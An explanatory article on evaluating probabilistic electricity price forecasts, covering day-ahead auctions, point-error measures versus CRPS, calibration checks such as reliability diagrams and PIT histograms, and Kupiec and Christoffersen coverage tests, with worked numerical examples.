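# Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts in Electricity Markets: Calibration, Sharpness and Proper Scoring Rules

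## What is a probabilistic forecast of an electricity price?

A probabilistic forecast of an electricity price assigns probabilities to the possible prices in a given delivery period. A point forecast is a single number, usually the mean or median. Generators, retailers and battery operators need forecasts because they must commit to selling or buying before they know the price. Until about 2014, researchers published almost only point forecasts. Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron (2022), in *Forecasting Electricity Prices*, date the change to GEFCom2014, an international competition whose price track ranked entrants on their quantile forecasts. They estimate that even in 2022, no more than 15% of articles dealt with intervals or distributions.

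### The day-ahead auction

Most of this research concerns the day-ahead market, an auction for electricity to be delivered the next day. On the European exchange EPEX SPOT (2024), the auction runs every day of the year, and in most countries the order book closes at noon. Bidders do not see each other's orders. The exchange then adds up the sell orders into a supply curve and the buy orders into a demand curve, and sets the price where the two cross. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/1222* (2015), all accepted bids for the same period and bidding zone (an area with one wholesale price, often a whole country) receive the same price. If a wind farm offers power at 0 euros per megawatt-hour (EUR/MWh) and the last gas plant needed to meet demand offers it at 80 EUR/MWh, both receive 80 EUR/MWh.

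Most European countries pool their auctions in the Single Day-Ahead Coupling (SDAC). According to SDAC's information package (2025), one algorithm calculates prices and cross-border flows together.

The market closes at the same time for every period of the next day. A forecaster working on the morning before delivery therefore looks 12 to 14 hours ahead for the first hour of the day and 36 to 38 hours ahead for the last. The forecaster then learns all the prices at once. For this reason, Maciejowska and colleagues treat a day's prices as one set of numbers drawn together.

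That set used to have 24 members. The coupled European auction moved to quarter-hourly prices on 30 September 2025, for delivery on 1 October (NEMO Committee, *15-Minute MTU in SDAC Was Implemented*, 2025), so a normal day now has 96 prices. EPEX SPOT (2025) kept its hourly contracts alongside the new ones and did not make the change in Great Britain or Switzerland. Ireland was exempt for 2025. Most research still uses hourly prices. For example, *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) uses data up to the end of 2025 but aggregates the quarter-hourly series to hourly values.

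### Why prices spike and turn negative

Electricity storage is scarce, so production has to match consumption from moment to moment, and the price depends on the most expensive plant the market needs. For example, the highest German price of 2025 was 583.40 EUR/MWh, for the hour from 17:00 on Monday 20 January, according to SMARD's *Record high for solar generation in each quarter* (2026), a review on the German network regulator's data site. Forecasts for that hour put consumption at 69.7 GWh and wind and solar output at only about 3.4 GWh, which left about 66 GWh for other plants and imports to cover. The average price over the year was 89.32 EUR/MWh.

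Prices fall below zero when a lot of inflexible generation meets low demand, typically on summer weekends and public holidays. An operator who finds it costly to stop and restart a plant may prefer to pay someone to take the power. In Germany, prices were negative in 573 of the 8,760 hours in 2025, with a minimum of −250.32 EUR/MWh. The range of possible prices can also change. The floor for the coupled auction dropped from −500 to −600 EUR/MWh on 28 May 2026, according to the NEMO Committee's *Harmonised minimum clearing price for SDAC to be set to -600 EUR/MWh* (2026).

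The same pattern also occurs within each day. ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, describes in *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026) how solar power pushes midday prices down, sometimes below zero, and how prices rise again in the evening as the sun sets and gas plants take over. The average gap between a day's lowest and highest price was about five times as large in 2025 as in 2020.

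A forecaster's uncertainty therefore differs from hour to hour. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, compared British prices in 2023 and 2024 with the forecast residual load, which is demand less wind and solar output. When that load was below 5 gigawatts, 10.1% of prices were negative, and above that level none were. At 30 gigawatts or more, the median price was 136.5 pounds per megawatt-hour (GBP/MWh), and 40.3% of prices exceeded 150 GBP/MWh. The extremes also change more from year to year than the median does. Between 2023 and 2025, the annual median in Britain moved within a band of about 18 GBP/MWh, while the annual maximum went from 260 to 620 GBP/MWh.

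### Four forms of the same forecast

The most complete description of a probabilistic forecast for a given hour is the predictive distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that the price will be x or less. For example, if the forecaster's median for a hypothetical hour early on a winter evening is 80 EUR/MWh, then F(80) is 0.5. If the forecaster also sees a one in ten chance of a price above 125 EUR/MWh, then F(125) is 0.9.

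A quantile forecast reads the same function in the other direction: it starts from a probability, the quantile level, and gives the price. The invented hour might have these quantiles:

| Quantile level | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (EUR/MWh) | 35 | 48 | 66 | 80 | 97 | 125 | 160 |

A list of quantiles comes close to the full distribution if it has enough levels, such as the 99 percentiles. Many studies use fewer. Agrawal and O'Sullivan, for example, use eleven levels from 0.05 to 0.95, and such a list does not specify how low or high the price might go in the bottom and top 5% of the distribution.

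Two quantiles form a prediction interval. For the invented hour, the 90% interval runs from 35 to 160 EUR/MWh, with 5% of the probability below it and 5% above, and the 80% interval runs from 48 to 125 EUR/MWh. *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques* (O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues, 2025) gives the general definition, in which the quantiles at levels α and 1 − α enclose an interval with a nominal level of 1 − 2α. The 90% interval extends 45 EUR/MWh below the median and 80 EUR/MWh above it, because a shortage can raise the price more than a surplus would lower it. An interval carries less information than the full distribution because it doesn't show which prices inside it are more likely.

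Some forecasters also draw the distribution as a smooth density curve, which can misrepresent its shape. Ziel and Steinert, cited by Maciejowska and colleagues, studied the German supply and demand curves and found several peaks in the price distribution and lumps of probability at certain round prices.

The remaining form is a collection of simulated paths. Each path is one possible version of the next day, with a price for every hour. Out of a thousand paths, about 500 would have a price of 80 EUR/MWh or less in the invented hour, and about 50 would have a price above 160. Paths also show how prices in different hours move together, which 24 separate distributions do not. For example, if the following hour has the same quantiles as the invented one, the chance that both prices exceed 125 is 1% if the two hours are independent and 10% if they always spike together. The separate distributions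 are the same in both cases. Some decisions depend on these joint probabilities. Maciejowska and colleagues give the example of German renewable producers, who under the rules of the time could lose subsidy if the price stayed negative for six hours in a row.

### How forecasters produce a distribution

The most popular method adds past errors to a point forecast. Suppose the point forecast for the invented hour is 78 EUR/MWh, and over the past year the error (price minus forecast) had a 5th percentile of −43, a median of +2 and a 95th percentile of +82. Adding these to 78 gives 35, 80 and 160, as in the table. The point forecast often comes from LEAR, a linear regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights of its many inputs and drops the least useful. The simplest version of the method uses the same errors for every hour, so the interval is as wide on a quiet Sunday as on a winter evening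 when supply is tight. Conformal prediction also uses past errors and is designed to bring coverage to its target.

Quantile regression estimates each quantile directly, without a point forecast. For each quantile level, it fits a separate linear function of inputs such as past prices and demand and wind forecasts, using a loss that weights errors above and below the line differently. At level 0.95, the loss weights each euro by which the price exceeds the line 19 times as heavily as each euro by which it falls short, which pushes the line up until only about one price in twenty lies above it. Because the fits are separate, the 0.90 line can end up above the 0.95 line. Agrawal and O'Sullivan fix such crossings by sorting the quantiles.

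Quantile regression averaging (QRA) is quantile regression with point forecasts as the inputs. Agrawal and O'Sullivan, for instance, fit LEAR to the latest 364, 546 and 728 days, which gives three point forecasts for each hour. They then run a separate regression on these three forecasts for each of eleven quantile levels, so a forecast with little weight at the median may have a large weight in the upper tail.

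In distributional regression, the forecaster chooses a family of distributions and lets its parameters depend on the inputs. O'Connor and colleagues describe a common version with up to four parameters for the location, spread and shape. High forecast demand can then both raise the centre of the distribution and widen it. However, if no member of the assumed family resembles the real distribution, the prediction intervals may not achieve their nominal coverage.

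The distributional deep neural network (DDNN) uses the same idea but replaces the regression equations with a neural network. Lipiecki and Weron's version has two hidden layers and outputs four parameters for each of the 24 hours. These parameters define a Johnson's SU distribution, which can be skewed and heavy-tailed, and a formula converts them into the price at any quantile level.

Developers train foundation models, the newest type of forecasting model, on large collections of real or synthetic data. A user can then supply recent prices and other inputs from a new market as context and get a forecast without refitting the model. The form of the output depends on the model. Amazon's Chronos-2 gives 21 quantiles, TabPFN from Prior Labs gives probabilities for a fixed set of price bins, and Amazon's Mitra gives only a mean, to which Lipiecki and Weron add a distribution based on past errors.

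### One draw from each distribution

Suppose the price in the invented hour turns out to be 130 EUR/MWh. The forecast gave a price that high a probability of slightly under 10%, so the outcome is unusual, but it does not show that the forecast was wrong or that a rival forecast with a median of 125 was right. The outcome is only one draw from the true distribution, which cannot be observed because nobody can rerun the auction a hundred times with the same weather, outages and bidders and count how often the price exceeds 125.

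Probabilistic forecasts can be judged only over a long series. If a forecaster issues a 90% interval for each of the 8,760 hours of a year, about 876 prices should fall outside their intervals. This count is evidence of how the forecaster generally performs, but it doesn't show whether the distribution for any single hour was right. It also combines winter evenings with summer middays, so intervals that are too wide in one kind of hour can offset intervals that are too narrow in another. The 8,760 hours also provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would, because the hours of a day share one auction, and a surprise in the wind forecast or a large outage can move many of their prices together.

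### Rolling tests and the information cut-off

The forecasts in such a series must be for days not used to fit the model, since a flexible enough model can reproduce old prices, including their noise, and still predict new ones badly. The usual procedure is a rolling out-of-sample test. The researcher fits the model to a window of past days, forecasts the next day, records the price, moves the window forward and repeats. This imitates what a trading desk does, and it lets the model adapt as fuel prices and the mix of power plants change. Lipiecki and Weron test this way on 1,826 auctions in each of three countries, covering 2021 to 2025, and retrain the DDNN every day on the latest 1,449 days. Agrawal and O'Sullivan test on 2025 alone and refit most of their models weekly. They chose the models' design using data from the second half of 2024, so that the test year could not influence it.

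A rolling window is not enough if the inputs come from the future. Every input must have been available, in the version used, before the auction closed. Agrawal and O'Sullivan set this out in unusual detail for the British auction, which closes at 09:20. For delivery on day D, with the forecast made on day D−1, their limits include these:

| Input | Latest version allowed |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead prices | Those for D−1, which cleared on D−2 |
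| Demand, wind and solar output on D | The last forecast issued before 09:20 on D−1 |
| Gas and carbon prices | The close on D−2 |
| Actual generation and cross-border flows | Those of D−2 |

The second row is probably the easiest to get wrong, because archives hold the actual wind output next to the forecast. In Germany on the evening of 20 January 2025, wind and solar produced about 4.6 gigawatt-hours, compared with a forecast of 3.4. Bidders had only forecasts, and SMARD notes that the forecast figures are the ones that matter for the day-ahead price. A researcher who gives a model the actual figure is giving it information that no bidder had. Published studies differ considerably in how strictly they enforce the cut-off, according to Agrawal and O'Sullivan, and a model's apparent skill is sensitive to it.

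For foundation models, the cut-off must also apply to the pretraining data, which may already include the test prices. Lipiecki and Weron excluded PriceFM, a model built for European electricity prices, because its training data run through 2024 and would have overlapped with most of their test period. TabPFN avoids the problem because its developers pretrained it only on synthetic data.

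## Why can the forecast with the smallest average error still mislead?

A rolling test leaves the researcher with a long list of forecasts and the prices that followed. The traditional way to summarise it is to reduce each forecast to one number, subtract that number from the price, and average the errors. Two averages dominate the literature. For n hours with prices y and point forecasts x, they are:

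- MAE = (1/n) Σ |y − x|
- RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (y − x)²]

Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are both in EUR/MWh, and both are zero only if every forecast is exact, but RMSE gives large errors more weight. If a forecaster misses a single hour of the year by 500 EUR/MWh, that hour adds about 0.06 to the year's MAE but raises an RMSE of 20 to about 20.7.

### What each measure rewards

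Suppose a forecaster has a predictive distribution for the price and must pick one number x from it. Raising x by a cent adds a cent to the absolute error if the price turns out lower than x, and removes a cent if it turns out higher. The increase lowers the expected error as long as the price is more likely to be above x than below it, so the best choice for absolute error is the median. The expected squared error equals the variance of the price plus (mean − x)². Only the second term depends on x, so the best choice for squared error is the mean.

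The mean and median of a symmetric distribution are equal, but electricity prices are often skewed. In one hour, for example, the price might have a 90% chance of being 80 EUR/MWh and a 10% chance of being 280 EUR/MWh. Two forecasters know this, but one reports the median and the other the mean.

| Point forecast | Expected absolute error | Root of expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (median) | 20 | 63.2 |
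| 100 (mean) | 36 | 60.0 |

Over many such hours, the forecaster who reports 80 has the lower MAE and the one who reports 100 has the lower RMSE, although they have the same beliefs about the price. Neither number shows that a price of 280 is possible.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) simulates a volatile asset value that is usually small and occasionally large. A "statistician" knows the process behind the values, including each day's variance, and forecasts the true mean. A "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist has the lower mean absolute error (MAE), at 0.96 against 0.97, while the statistician has the lower mean squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61. The statistician has the higher MAE only because he reports the mean, whereas the median minimizes expected absolute error. In this simulation, the median is less than half the mean.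 A forecaster with the same knowledge who reports the median gets an MAE of 0.86.

Gneiting advises anyone requesting a point forecast to specify in advance either the error measure or the feature of the distribution they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile. If they name a feature, the error measure should be consistent for it, meaning that reporting that feature minimises the expected error.

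Electricity researchers disagree on whether forecasts should target the mean or the median. Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, prefer absolute errors because profits and costs in most electricity trading depend linearly on the price and on the forecast error. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025) uses RMSE as its main measure because the mean is usually what matters in markets. Linearity seems to support the mean as well. A generator that sells 1 MWh at the auction price earns that price, so its average revenue is the mean price, not the median. Absolute error would suit a company that loses a fixed amount for each euro of error in either direction, which is probably rarer.

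Maciejowska and colleagues recommend reporting both absolute and squared error measures. Researchers usually fit regressions by minimising squared errors but often train neural networks on absolute errors, so a comparison on one measure alone could favour one type of model. The effect may be small in practice, since Serafin and Weron (2025), in *Loss functions in regression models*, cite Koutsandreas and colleagues, who found that fitting a model on one criterion and judging it on another made no significant difference to its accuracy. But when models perform similarly, their ranking can depend on the measure. In Lipiecki and Weron's Polish tests, Chronos-2 has a lower MAE than LEAR (14.76 against 14.86) but a higher RMSE (24.59 against 24.31). They use the median of each distribution as the point forecast for both measures, so the RMSE figures do not show what each model could achieve with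 its mean.

Percentage errors, common in business forecasting, are even worse for electricity. Dividing by a price near zero produces enormous values, so periods of low prices dominate the average, as Lago and colleagues note. The measure also favours forecasts that are far too low. In Gneiting's simulation, the pessimist's average percentage error is about one-eighteenth of the statistician's.

### Two days with the same point forecast

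Even a well-chosen point forecast leaves out the spread. For example, the predictive distribution for the same hour on two days might be normal with a median of 80 EUR/MWh, but with a standard deviation of 10 EUR/MWh on the calm day and 40 EUR/MWh on the uncertain day. Real price distributions are rarely so symmetric, but here the mean equals the median, so the best point forecast is 80 EUR/MWh on both days under either MAE or RMSE.

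The operator of a gas plant with a running cost of 100 EUR/MWh submits a sell order at that price. The plant runs if the auction price reaches 100, and it earns the auction price even if that is higher. Suppose the price forecast is a normal distribution with mean 80 and standard deviation σ, and let z = (100 − 80)/σ. The chance of running is then 1 − Φ(z), and the expected margin is σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and density of the standard normal distribution.

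| | Calm day (σ = 10) | Uncertain day (σ = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast (EUR/MWh) | 80 | 80 |
| Chance of running | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| Average margin when running (EUR/MWh) | 3.7 | 25.6 |
| Expected margin (EUR/MWh) | 0.085 | 7.9 |

The expected margin is about 93 times as large on the uncertain day, because the plant runs more often and earns more when it does. An operator who used only the point forecast would expect to earn nothing on either day, since the forecast price of 80 is below the plant's break-even price of 100. That estimate is wrong because the plant stands idle when the price is below 100, so a wider price distribution adds profitable outcomes without adding losses.

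The operator doesn't need a forecast to place the sell order, because 100 is the right limit on both days. But the operator may also have to decide when to schedule maintenance, or whether to pay for staff and gas in advance. If keeping the plant ready costs 3 EUR per megawatt-hour of capacity, doing so is worthwhile only on the uncertain day.

Two forecasters can have the same average error even if only one of them knows how the two days differ. Suppose a rival also forecasts 80 on both days but always uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 29.2, the typical size of the errors over the two kinds of day together. Both forecasters will have exactly the same MAE and RMSE, whatever the prices turn out to be. But the rival expects a margin of about 4.3 EUR/MWh on both days, which is 50 times the correct figure on the calm day and little more than half the correct figure on the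 uncertain one.

### When the best number is a quantile

The gas plant's margin depends on the upper tail of the price distribution. For some other decisions, we can calculate exactly which point of a distribution matters. The standard example is a wind producer who sells in the day-ahead auction before knowing how much the wind will blow, so the uncertain quantity is output rather than price.

Muñoz, Pinson and Kazempour (2022), in *Online Decision Making for Trading Wind Energy*, set out the problem for markets with two-price settlement of imbalances. A producer who delivers less than promised must buy the missing energy at or above the day-ahead price. One who delivers more sells the surplus at or below it. Let p be the day-ahead price, E the actual output and q the quantity offered. Let a be the cost of each megawatt-hour of shortfall, meaning the amount paid above p, and b the cost of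 each megawatt-hour of surplus, meaning the amount lost relative to p. Then:

Revenue = pE − a × max(q − E, 0) − b × max(E − q, 0)

If the producer is too small to affect prices, the term pE does not depend on the offer, so the best offer is the one with the lowest expected imbalance cost. Write G(q) for the probability that output is q or less, and consider offering slightly more than q. With probability G(q), output falls short and each extra unit costs a. With probability 1 − G(q), output exceeds the offer and each extra unit saves b. The producer should raise the offer until the two balance:

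a × G(q) = b × (1 − G(q)), which gives G(q) = b/(a + b)

The best offer is therefore a quantile of the output distribution, and the two costs determine which one. The producer does not know these costs in advance either, so Muñoz and colleagues use average costs.

Suppose a shortfall costs 30 EUR/MWh on average and a surplus costs 10. The best offer is then the 0.25 quantile (10/40) of the output forecast. If that forecast is normal with a mean of 50 MWh and a standard deviation of 10, the best offer is about 43.3 MWh. Its expected imbalance cost is about 127 EUR for the hour, compared with 160 EUR for an offer of 50, so the producer saves about a fifth by offering less than the mean. If the two costs were equal, the best offer would be the median, which also minimizes the expected MAE.

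Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order papers before knowing the demand. Muñoz and colleagues trace its use for wind to Bremnes in 2004 and to Pinson and colleagues in 2007. Gneiting's *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (2011) shows more generally that quantiles are the best point forecasts for a family of loss functions that may penalize underprediction and overprediction differently, and that a quantile is best only for loss functions in that family.

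The rule assumes that the producer cares only about average profit. By using average costs, it also treats the size of the penalties as unrelated to the producer's own output, although strong wind across a region could affect both. Its main limit is that it depends on how the market settles imbalances. If the same price applies to shortfalls and surpluses, each megawatt-hour moved into the auction earns the difference between the day-ahead price and the imbalance price. The producer should then offer as much as possible when the expected difference is positive and nothing when it is negative. *Risk Constrained Trading Strategies for Stochastic Generation with a Single-Price Balancing Market* (2017) points out that this decision doesn't require a forecast of the level of wind output.

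Few producers would want to take such extreme positions. *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme* (2025) caps the expected squared difference between output and offer. That quantity equals the variance of output plus the squared distance between the offer and mean output, so the cap limits how far the offer can be from the mean. A wind farm may thus need a quantile under one set of rules and a mean and variance under another. A forecast of the whole distribution provides all three, so the forecaster does not have to know which rules apply.

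### A reversal in the Polish market

The same problem appears in real comparisons of forecasters. The table gives some of Lipiecki and Weron's results for Poland from 2021 to 2025. The CRPS scores the whole predictive distribution, also in EUR/MWh, and lower is better.

| Model | MAE | RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAR with conformal prediction | 14.86 | 24.31 | 11.44 |
| DDNN | 14.97 | 24.70 | 10.96 |
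| Mitra with conformal prediction | 14.78 | 23.50 | 11.33 |

LEAR has a lower point error than the DDNN but a higher CRPS. The gap is less than 1% in MAE and about 4% in CRPS. Lipiecki and Weron report no significance test between these two models, and the DDNN is ahead on all three measures in Germany and Spain, so LEAR's small lead on MAE may well be due to chance. The result for Mitra is more certain, because it beats the DDNN on both point measures at the 1% significance level, yet its CRPS is still higher.

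The MAE in this study depends only on the median of each distribution, so two models with equally good medians will have much the same MAE even if the rest of their distributions differ. LEAR and Mitra base the spread of their distributions on past errors, whereas the DDNN can produce a narrow distribution for a calm day and a wide one for an uncertain day. This is probably why the DDNN does better on CRPS, although the study does not separate this effect from those of other differences between the models.

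### What point error is still good for

Point errors remain useful for checking the centre of a distribution. A large MAE or RMSE is often the first sign of a problem with the inputs or the fit. For methods that add past errors to a point forecast, a more accurate point forecast usually leads to narrower intervals.

Judging whether an MAE is large requires a benchmark, because an error of 15 EUR/MWh is more serious in a quiet market than in a crisis year. Lago and colleagues recommend dividing the MAE by that of a naive forecast over the same test period, preferably one that uses the price from the same hour a week earlier. A ratio below 1 means the model beats the naive forecast. Dividing this way makes results from different markets easier to compare but doesn't change the ranking of models within each market.

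For some decisions, a trader needs only a point forecast. In *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, Hirsch and Ziel (2026) write the revenue from orders without a price limit as a linear function of prices, so expected revenue depends only on the mean price in each hour. Serafin and Weron's battery strategy works this way, picking the hours with the lowest and highest predicted prices and trading if the predicted gain exceeds a threshold. If the battery loses 10% of the energy in charging and 10% in discharging, and the mean prices are 40 and 100 EUR/MWh, the expected gain is 0.9 × 100 − 40/0.9, or about 45.6 EUR. The spread around those means would matter only to a trader who wanted to limit the risk of a loss. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025) argue in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets* that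 even for such trades, MAE and RMSE are an imperfect guide to a forecast's economic value.

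## When is a forecast calibrated, and how can one tell?

A trader who uses more than the mean or median of a forecast relies on its probabilities being right. A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. About 5% of prices should exceed their 0.95 quantiles, about 25% should be at or below their 0.25 quantiles, and the observed share should match the forecast probability at every other level. Checking this requires both the forecasts and the actual prices.

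### Coverage

The simplest check is to count how many prices fell inside their prediction intervals. Suppose a forecaster issues a 90% interval for the same delivery hour on each of 365 days, and 51 prices fall outside. The coverage is then 314/365, or 86%.

Prices outside the interval should also be split evenly between its two sides, so a 90% interval should have about 5% of prices below it and 5% above. If 10% are above and none below, the coverage is exactly right but both ends of the interval are too low.

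Correct coverage at one nominal level does not guarantee correct coverage at another. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) compares three methods of predicting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind farm in the north-western United States. For one method, an autoregression with a normal predictive distribution, the 90% intervals covered 90.4% of the 5,136 outcomes, the closest of the three to the target. But its 50% intervals covered 55.6%, the furthest from the target, so its distributions were too spread out in the middle.

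### Reliability diagrams for quantiles

A reliability diagram checks calibration at many quantile levels at once. For each level, the researcher calculates the share of prices at or below the forecast quantile and plots that share against the level. The points for a calibrated forecaster lie close to the diagonal.

For example, suppose the true price distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 20 EUR/MWh every day. Two forecasters have the right mean, but one uses a standard deviation of 16 (underdispersed) and the other 25 (overdispersed). A third has the right standard deviation but a mean that is 10 EUR/MWh too low. Over a long period, these are the shares of prices at or below each quantile:

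| Quantile level | Too narrow | Too wide | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 29.5% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 30.9% |
| 0.75 | 70.5% | 80.0% | 56.9% |
| 0.95 | 90.6% | 98.0% | 87.4% |

The narrow forecaster's curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, and the wide forecaster's curve does the opposite. The low forecaster's curve is below the diagonal throughout. Coverage alone would separate these faults less clearly, because the 90% intervals of the narrow and low forecasters both contain too few outcomes (81% and 86%).

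Even a perfect forecaster's reliability diagram will usually stray from the diagonal, because the sample is finite. With one year of prices for one delivery hour, the observed share of prices below the forecast median has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

### The PIT histogram

The probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), is the forecast probability of a price at or below the observed price y. In the invented winter hour, the 0.90 quantile was 125 EUR/MWh and the 0.95 quantile was 160, so the observed price of 130 has a PIT of about 0.91.

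If the forecast is correct, the PIT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Take any probability p, and assume that F is continuous and increasing. The PIT is p or less exactly when the price is at or below the p quantile. If F is the true distribution, the chance of that is p, by the definition of a quantile:

P(F(y) ≤ p) = P(y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = F(F⁻¹(p)) = p

A variable that is below p with probability p, for every p between 0 and 1, is uniform. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of F, so a researcher can pool PIT values from calm and uncertain days even though each day has a different distribution. Steinbakk, Lenkoski and colleagues (2018) use this property to assess the reliability of forecasts for Nord Pool, the Nordic power exchange, in *Using published bid/ask curves to error dress spot electricity price forecasts*.

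Researchers usually plot the PIT values as a histogram, which should be roughly flat. The three faulty forecasters above would produce these shapes:

- **U-shaped.** The narrow forecaster has 15.3% of PIT values in the lowest tenth and 15.3% in the highest, but only 8.0% in each of the two middle tenths. Too many prices land in the tails of the forecast.
- **Humped.** The wide forecaster has 5.5% in each outer tenth and 12.4% in each of the middle two.
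- **Sloping.** The low forecaster has 3.7% in the lowest tenth, rising steadily to 21.7% in the highest. If the forecasts were too high, the histogram would slope the other way.

A year of data for one delivery hour puts an average of 36.5 PIT values in each bar of a ten-bar histogram. The standard deviation of each count is about 5.7, so adjacent bars of 30 and 43 are unremarkable. Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bars generally adequate. For small samples, they suggest plotting the cumulative share of PIT values instead, which amounts to a reliability diagram for every quantile level.

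If an electricity price forecast gives positive probability to a price of exactly zero, F jumps there and the PIT is no longer uniform. The usual remedy is to draw a random number between the bottom and the top of the jump. If the forecast is a list of quantiles, the researcher knows only which two quantile levels the PIT lies between. When the lowest level is 0.05, the researcher cannot check the distribution within the bottom 5%.

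The rank histogram is the equivalent for a set of simulated prices. If there are 99 simulated prices for an hour, the observed price can take any of 100 ranks among them. The ranks are equally likely if the observed price is statistically interchangeable with the simulated ones, a condition that *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) calls exchangeability.

### Testing the number of misses

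The forecaster with 51 misses in 365 days should have had about 36.5. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, electricity researchers often use a test from banking, which Kupiec (1995) proposed in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. Banks report a value-at-risk, a loss they expect to exceed on only a small, stated share of days, and the test compares that share with the actual share.

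Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, gives the formula. For x misses in T days, with a promised miss rate m and an observed rate r = x/T, the statistic is:

LR = 2 × [x ln(r/m) + (T − x) ln((1 − r)/(1 − m))]

LR is zero if r equals m and grows as they move apart. In the example, m is 0.10 and r is 51/365, or 0.1397. The first term is 51 × ln(1.397) = 17.060 and the second is 314 × ln(0.9559) = −14.175. Their sum is 2.885, and LR is twice that, or about 5.77.

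If the true miss rate is 10% and the misses are independent, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The forecaster's LR is 5.77, so the forecaster fails at the 5% level. A forecaster who met both conditions would get a value at least that high in roughly one year out of sixty.

Passing the test is weaker evidence of calibration than it may seem. Any count from 26 to 48 misses passes, or coverage between 86.8% and 92.9%. If an interval's true coverage is 87%, a test on a year of data will detect the shortfall only a little over 40% of the time. Banks have a similar problem. Campbell cites Kupiec's calculation that if a bank's stated 1% loss level is really its 3% level, a one-year test detects the error 65% of the time and a two-year test about 90%.

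Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, apply the test to three years of day-ahead forecasts (2022 to 2024), separately for each delivery hour. These are some of their results for 95% intervals:

| Method | Germany: coverage | Germany: hours passed | Spain: coverage | Spain: hours passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample errors | 92.6% | 2 of 24 | 93.3% | 6 of 24 |
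| Historical simulation | 94.4% | 22 of 24 | 94.7% | 24 of 24 |
| Quantile regression | 93.6% | 11 of 24 | 93.8% | 13 of 24 |

All three methods start from the same type of linear regression. The in-sample method adds the regression's errors on the data used to fit it, which are smaller than its errors on new days, so the intervals are too narrow. Historical simulation uses errors from days outside the fitting window. The quantile regression takes the point forecast as its only input. Its coverage in Germany is only about 1.5 percentage points short, but with three years of data that shortfall is enough for it to fail the test in more than half of the hours. A perfect forecaster tested 24 times at the 5% level would fail about once on average, so passing 22 of the 24 tests is no cause for concern.

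### Misses that come in clusters

Kupiec's statistic depends only on the number of misses. With 37 misses in a year, LR is about 0.01 whether they are scattered across the year or all fall in one cold spell. For an electricity retailer that buys at the auction price, misses clustered in a cold spell would be much worse, because the unexpectedly high costs would come one after another.

Clusters of misses usually mean that the intervals adapt too slowly. As Lopez (1998) explains in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, a forecaster who ignores changes in volatility may have the right coverage on average but the wrong coverage at any given time.

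Clustering also makes the test unreliable, because the critical value of 3.84 is derived for independent misses. If misses tend to follow one another, the yearly count varies more than it would if they were independent. With the amount of clustering in the example below, a forecaster whose long-run coverage is exactly right would fail about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

For a single delivery hour, misses on successive days should be independent. Today's price has been public since yesterday's auction, so the forecast of tomorrow's price should already account for a miss today. Misses in different hours of the same day are not independent, so pooling all 8,760 hours of a year into one Kupiec test would overstate the evidence. It is better to test each hour separately.

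Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, criticised earlier work for testing only average coverage and proposed a broader set of tests. His independence test compares the miss rate on days after a miss with the rate on days after a hit. Suppose the forecaster with 37 misses had hits on the first and last days of the year. The remaining days might divide like this:

| | Miss | Hit | Miss rate |
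|---|---|---|---|
| Day after a miss | 10 | 27 | 27.0% |
| Day after a hit | 27 | 300 | 8.3% |

Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, write the statistic as twice the difference between two log-likelihoods. One allows the two miss rates to differ, and the other uses the overall rate of 37/364 for every day:

- Separate rates: 10 ln(0.270) + 27 ln(0.730) + 27 ln(0.083) + 300 ln(0.917) = −114.8
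- One rate: 37 ln(0.102) + 327 ln(0.898) = −119.6

Twice the unrounded difference is 9.7. The critical value is again 3.84, so the forecaster clearly fails despite having almost exactly the right number of misses. The sum of the Kupiec and independence statistics tests both properties jointly, with a critical value of 5.99.

The independence test compares only consecutive days, so it could fail to detect misses that recur every Monday. Christoffersen and Pelletier propose looking at the gaps between misses instead. With a 90% interval, the average gap should be ten days, and the chance of a miss tomorrow should be the same however long ago the last one was. Too many very short and very long gaps are a sign of clustering.

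More elaborate tests still fail to detect many faults in small samples. Lopez simulated 250-day series of returns with changing volatility and tested several ways of setting a 1% loss level. One method took the level from the previous 500 returns, much as the simplest electricity methods take their intervals from past errors. The Kupiec test rejected this method in only 23% of the simulations and the joint test in 33%. Tests are more likely to detect a fault in a 90% price interval, which should have about 25 misses in 250 days, than in a 1% loss level, which should have two or three.

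### Four forecasters

A forecaster can pass all of these tests and still be worse than a rival. In Weron and Maciejowska's German results, historical simulation passes the Kupiec test in twice as many hours as quantile regression, but its CRPS, which scores the whole distribution, is about 3% worse (16.74 against 16.23 EUR/MWh).

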